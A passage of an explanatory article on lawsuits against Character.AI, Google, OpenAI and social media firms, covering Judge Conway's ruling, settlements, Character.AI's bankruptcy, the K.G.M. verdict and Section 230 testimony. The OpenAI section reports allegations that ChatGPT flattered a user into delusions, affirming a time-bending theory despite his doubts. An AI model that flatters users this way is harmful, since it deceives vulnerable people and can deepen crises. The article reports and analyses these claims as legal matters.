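The company then had to show that those rights were at stake, which meant showing that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that the comparison needed a reason behind it. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind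 of system that generates a chatbot's text.)

Conway looked for guidance in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett suggested that when people write an algorithm to remove a particular viewpoint, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. If they tell an AI tool to remove whatever it classifies as "hateful", it is less clear that a human has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

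Goldman found this plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. Goldman also pointed out that Barrett wrote only for herself, and that Conway had ignored an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims against the game platform Roblox on First Amendment grounds. The criticism is strong if the question is what a user receives, because a reader can learn from a paragraph, or be moved by it, whoever or whatever composed it. But Conway was asking whether anyone had expressed something through the output, and the defendants had given her little on that question. Even a ruling that the output is speech would not have ended the case, since people can be liable for some kinds of speech, such as fraud.

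Judge Conway postponed the question of whether chatbot output counts as speech, and the company could have raised it again once there was evidence about how the system worked. Garcia's own lawyers have overstated what she won in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, which says Conway concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed to count as speech.

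#### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let the case against it continue on two theories. The first treats Google as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its part is defective, or if it plays a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes that product defective. Conway said it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

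The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway thought the internal warnings about LaMDA could support an inference that Google had that knowledge. As for help, the Supreme Court had held in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists by running a service open to everyone, but Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to one customer.

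The order's component theory depends on Google's alleged involvement in this particular app. It is therefore narrower than Goldman feared when he warned that it could make any developer who licenses a language model liable for whatever its customers build. His objection to the finding on knowledge is stronger. A warning about a model in 2021 proves little about an app that another company released a year later, because that company may have fixed the problem in the meantime. Google had also not yet been able to offer evidence on the point.

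The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway rejected the argument but let them raise it again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence about their control of the company. Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision, and Character.AI said it would keep fighting, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

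### The Texas, Colorado and New York suits

By then two Texas parents had brought a second case against the same defendants, filed in December 2024 on behalf of their children. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* confirms that the same two organisations represented the parents. The complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), combined strict liability and negligence with a claim under the Texas consumer protection statute, and asked for an injunction as well as money. Its front page carries the docket number of Garcia's Florida case, evidently left over from the earlier document.

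Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. The families blamed the companies for harm that included a child's suicide, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quoted one complaint as saying that the programmers had "slapped a safe for kids rating" on a product designed to abuse children.

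Character.AI had meanwhile tried to move the Texas dispute into arbitration, a private process without a jury, citing the terms users accept when they sign up. It is doubtful that such terms bind a child, because minors can cancel most contracts they make. Garcia had used that rule in Florida to disavow any contract her son might have made with the company. The Texas case settled before any court ruled on the substance of the claims.

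### Settlement, dismissal and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Florida reported that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Conway closed the case. They had 90 days to complete the agreement or ask her to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and the other defendants also settled four cases in Texas, Colorado and New York, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are confidential, so the public does not know how much the families received or how much of it Google paid.

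About a week later, SMVLC and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and saying that the families would continue their advocacy. This was very different from what Bergman had said in October 2024. In between, in the autumn of 2025, the company had stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But the two sides presumably negotiated the statement along with the settlement, so it is poor evidence of what Bergman thinks of the app's safety.

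The settlement paperwork took until October. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets published by an app company, dates Garcia's dismissal to 15 October and the Texas one to 21 October. Both dismissals were "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The New York family's filing explains some of the delay. Their agreement was part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July. A referee then had to approve each family's share. Moen counts four dismissed suits, while Duffy counted five settlements; the case missing from Moen's count is probably the second Colorado one.

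The referee finished on 11 October. The next day Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bergman declined to comment, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

The lawsuits were one cause of Character.AI's collapse. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that puts high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to the cost of development, and puts its debts at more than $50 million. Character.AI was also competing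 with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, whose owners are far larger. None of these accounts shows how much each cause contributed.

Character.AI sought a sale in bankruptcy, whereas asbestos manufacturers had used bankruptcy to set up trusts for future claimants. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company expected to complete a sale by early December 2026 and said it would otherwise wind the platform down. A family that had not yet sued would normally have to claim against whatever money remained. This makes the untested theory against Google more valuable, just as solvent defendants mattered more in asbestos cases once the insulation makers had failed.

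### The suits against OpenAI

In November 2025, two months before the Character.AI settlement, SMVLC and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Some concern people who died by suicide, and others concern people who survived a mental health crisis. The plaintiffs particularly criticise ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

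Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin in his early thirties, is one of the survivors. According to Jain, ChatGPT told him that he had discovered a theory for bending time and could use it to help his grandfather and people who were ill. When Irwin repeatedly expressed doubt, it replied that he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. He was later held several times in medical and psychiatric facilities against his will. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people, roughly 80 per cent of them men, had contacted her organisation about harm they attributed to chatbots. People who contact a lawyer are not a representative sample of users, so these figures provide little evidence of how common such episodes are.

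Irwin's case would test the product theory harder than Garcia's did. He was an adult, so an age check would have made no difference, and he was using a general assistant, not an app built for role-play. The content of the answers allegedly harmed him. His lawyers can describe memory as a feature that OpenAI chose to add, much like Snapchat's Speed Filter. Agreeableness is harder to describe that way. It may well result from how a company trains its model, which is a design decision, but users encounter it only through the chatbot's statements, and Conway had excluded claims that arise from "ideas or expressions". The California courts are not bound by her reasoning or by Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling that social media platforms are not products, though OpenAI will probably rely on Kuhl's ruling.

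OpenAI will probably also contest causation. Irwin had confided in ChatGPT after a break-up, and OpenAI can ask whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. His lawyers have a written log of his exposure, which asbestos lawyers seldom had. The log should show what ChatGPT wrote to him and when, and whether he was already deluded before its replies began to agree with him.

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" in a statement to the Bureau. It said it had kept improving ChatGPT's training, with advice from clinicians, so that the model would recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world help. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* notes that similar precautions helped OpenAI defeat an earlier defamation claim by a radio host over false statements by ChatGPT. The article also raises a privacy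 concern, because a chatbot has to monitor what people tell it in private to detect signs of crisis.

As of late October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

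## The 2026 verdict, testimony to Congress and present role

K.G.M., a young woman from Chico, brought the first of the California state cases to reach a jury, suing Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Judge Kuhl presided over the bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what the rest of a large group of cases is worth. About 2,000 related suits by parents and school districts were pending.

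Bergman represented K.G.M. and had helped start the litigation in 2022, but Mark Lanier, a Texas trial lawyer, led the case in court. He questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and gave the closing argument. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, shows that Rachel Lanier, who heads the Lanier firm's Los Angeles office, also tried the case. When Bergman told senators that "we just completed a trial", he was speaking for several firms.

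### The trial of K.G.M.'s claims

K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), an NPR report, describes her testimony that she would run to the school bathroom to count the "likes" on her posts and that she withdrew from friends and family. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, while comparing herself with others and altering her photos with beauty filters.

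Her lawyers blamed those filters, along with endless feeds, constant notifications and videos that play automatically. They showed the jury a Meta document about winning over teenagers that included the line "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. His answer relied on the assumption that people leave apps that make them unhappy, but K.G.M.'s case was that compulsive users come back anyway.

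Meta and Google's defence concentrated on causation. They cited medical records that indicated abuse at home and noted that K.G.M.'s therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. They argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. YouTube also argued that it is a streaming service, not social media. TikTok and Snap had settled for undisclosed sums before the trial, so the jury did not decide whether they were liable.

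The jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in K.G.M.'s illness. She did not have to prove that they were the only cause, or even the main one. Asbestos plaintiffs, who have often breathed in dust from several companies' products, rely on the same idea. This test helped her lawyers respond to the therapist's silence and the troubles at home, because depression can have several substantial causes.

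On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies were negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent, or about $4.2 million, and Google's was about $1.8 million. Mark Lanier had shown the jurors a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' worth. He said afterwards that he had expected a larger sum.

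The jury decided only whether the companies had been careless in designing and running their apps, because Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in 2023. NPR called the verdict the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products, but that description fits the lawyers' argument better than the legal finding. The punitive award does go beyond carelessness, because California allows such damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

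State governments have won far larger sums from Meta in their own cases. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states in August. If all of the roughly 2,000 related suits ended in awards the size of K.G.M.'s, several companies would together owe about $12 billion.

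### The appeal and the later cases

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the companies would set out their arguments in later filings. Both companies will very likely cite Section 230, because their lawyers asked throughout the trial whether the evidence strayed into other people's posts.

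The appeal could matter more than the verdict, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, while a published appellate ruling would bind trial judges throughout California, including those hearing the suits against OpenAI. A ruling on how to distinguish design from expression could affect Bergman's chatbot cases even if it did not address chatbots.

Later plaintiffs have settled or withdrawn before a jury could decide their claims. In July a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). He may have been satisfied with those settlements or thought his claim against Meta was weak.

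The next Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in late October. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) identifies the plaintiffs as K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., who was 16. They alleged that addictive design had caused depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap, the last defendant, had settled with both.

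K.G.M.'s case was therefore still the only one in the Los Angeles group with a verdict. A single $6 million award that is under appeal gives the parties little basis for estimating what the other suits are worth. The settlements suggest that the companies would rather pay than risk a second loss, but the amounts are undisclosed, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much they would pay to avoid one.

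### What Bergman asked Congress to do

On 18 March, while K.G.M.'s jury was still deliberating, Bergman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. He brought the parents of three children who had died by suicide. Bergman (2026), in *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, asked for reforms to "restore the important statute to its laudatory purpose", but still did not favour repeal. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, a Tech Policy Press record of the hearing, noted that senators of both parties also largely rejected repeal but showed little sign of agreeing on an alternative.

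Bergman wanted Congress to keep Section 230's immunity for publishing other people's posts and to make clear that it does not cover a company's own design decisions. He illustrated the distinction with *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a Ninth Circuit case about fake profiles that a woman's former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in leaving them up, but she could sue over its broken promise to remove them. Both claims involved the same harm and differed only in the source of Yahoo's duty. Bergman said Section 230 should likewise not bar claims based on the duty to design a product with reasonable care.

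He also asked the committee to reaffirm aims already in the statute, such as giving users control over what they receive and helping parents restrict what their children see. He offered no draft wording in his spoken answers, but a bill from Senator John Curtis of Utah is close to what Bergman described. It would withdraw Section 230's protection from platforms that fail to meet a duty of care.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii objected that asking Congress for a new law could look like an admission that existing law does not allow design claims, when Bergman tells judges that it does. Bergman replied that more children would die while the courts worked it out. He also acknowledged that his firm avoids dismissal "sometimes, not other times", and described a suit on behalf of a 12-year-old whom Snapchat's friend recommendations had connected to a man who sexually abused her. The judge found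 the result offensive to the conscience but dismissed the case.

His account of what counts as design was less consistent. He told Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts that the algorithms work without regard to content, and that "moon beams and rainbows" would do as long as the child became addicted. But he told another senator that a platform should be liable for showing a girl material promoting anorexia only if it feeds her the material unasked to keep her attention, not if she seeks it out. This second argument depends on the posts being harmful, while the first applies whatever they contain. The second therefore comes much closer to the claims about recommendations that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had barred in federal court.

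In his written testimony, Bergman tries to reconcile the two. In a passage quoted in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew P. Bergman Gives Testimony on Section 230 Reform to Senate Committee*, he wrote that neither his suits nor any new law should limit a platform's capacity to filter, prioritise or label posts. Presenting other people's content is part of social media, he wrote, "but how they do so is the key issue". However, a feed that ranks posts to hold a user's attention is also prioritising them, so his position does not settle how the law should treat such ranking, which is the hardest case.

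Bergman said less about AI. He told Markey that SMVLC brought the first chatbot case, on behalf of Megan Garcia, and "successfully overcame a First Amendment challenge". That description is generous, because Judge Conway's order put off deciding whether chatbot output is speech. He called the harm "basically a design flaw" and said that AI does a lot of good but companies must plan for safety. When Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked why the country needed a legal framework for AI, he cited his clients' deaths and proposed no particular rule. His answer on whether AI output is speech was "sometimes yes, sometimes no".

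### The case against narrowing Section 230

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation work at Stanford, conceded that the law is not sacred or even well written. Keller (2026), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, calls it "widely maligned" but warns that harms would almost certainly follow without it. She asked senators to consider whether any change would be constitutional and whether it would make things worse.

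On the first test, she argued that the First Amendment protects much of the material parents most fear, including a good deal of content promoting eating disorders. Congress cannot order platforms to remove lawful speech. It also cannot order them to show that speech to fewer people, because the Supreme Court examines a burden on speech as strictly as a ban. Changing Section 230 would not give Congress either power.

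Her second test concerned how companies behave when they face liability. Under copyright law and Europe's Digital Services Act, platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints about lawful posts, and the cheapest response is to take the posts down. An exception for algorithms would concentrate this effect on recommendations, which accounted for at least 70 per cent of YouTube views at the time of *Gonzalez v. Google*. Keller expected a company liable for its recommendations to stop recommending accusations against powerful people, or videos by newcomers. Other platforms might stop moderating altogether, although they now voluntarily remove large amounts of material that encourages suicide.

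She also thought that reform would protect the largest companies from competition. Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, won the lawsuit against it but went bankrupt in the process. Section 230 lets a small company end a case early, whereas a First Amendment defence may take years.

The objection most relevant to Bergman's position came from Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, Farid Johnson (2026) argued that Section 230 already permits suits over harmful design, as *Lemmon v. Snap* showed, provided that the design is not itself expressive. She said narrowing the law would therefore do little for families and would give platforms a reason to delete any accusation they could not verify, including true ones. It would also affect online encyclopedias, comment sites and search engines.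 She compared amplifying a post through recommendations to a newspaper's choice of headline, which is an editorial decision.

She preferred to limit the personal data that platforms collect, since their recommendations depend on it, and to let users take their contacts to a competitor. If Congress did amend Section 230, she thought it should make immunity conditional on privacy, transparency and such portability. Keller favoured similar measures and suggested that competing services could offer parents a one-click way to protect a child, which would address Schatz's complaint that busy parents cannot manage a page of settings.

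Bergman answered that the First Amendment protected free expression for two centuries before Section 230 existed, and that courts know how to separate protected speech from libel or the grooming of children. This is persuasive about how courts would rule, but it does not resolve Keller's point about cost, because a small platform can go bankrupt before a court reaches the right answer. The opposing proposals for privacy rules might make feeds less compelling in future, but they would not compensate a family whose child has already been harmed, or give its lawyers access to internal documents.

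K.G.M. won a week later under existing law, which supports Farid Johnson's claim that families can already sue over design. If the appeals court reverses on Section 230 grounds, Bergman's request to Congress will look much stronger.

The witnesses agreed more about chatbots. Keller, Farid Johnson and Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, all said that Section 230 does not cover what a company's own AI system generates. Carson went further than Bergman and said that such output deserves no First Amendment protection.

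Congress returned to the subject on 13 May, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the verdicts and Rachel Lanier testified. In a statement issued before the hearing, Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law & Economics argued that the verdicts were the wrong model for federal law and objected to treating core features such as recommendations and notifications as product defects (ICLE, 2026).

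### Bergman's present role

Bergman still leads SMVLC and teaches part-time at Lewis & Clark Law School. Published counts of the firm's caseload include nearly 2,000 families and more than 2,500 clients. The larger number doesn't necessarily mean the caseload grew, since one family can include several clients.

In April 2026 he advised British officials. Earlier that year the House of Lords had voted 261 to 150 for an amendment that would keep under-16s off social media and require companies to run effective age checks. In his American suits, he seeks such checks indirectly, through claims for damages.

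The verdict brought more attention to the trial lawyers than to Bergman. NPR's report quotes Mark Lanier and Joseph VanZandt, who co-leads the families' litigation, but does not mention Bergman. The senators had treated him as an authority on the legal theory, and Schatz told him "I think you've got it right". Curtis, who also supports the approach, teased him that a lawyer would love a reform that led to lots of lawsuits. Bergman has a financial interest in the change he recommends, but his opponents' arguments about cost and free speech do not depend on that.
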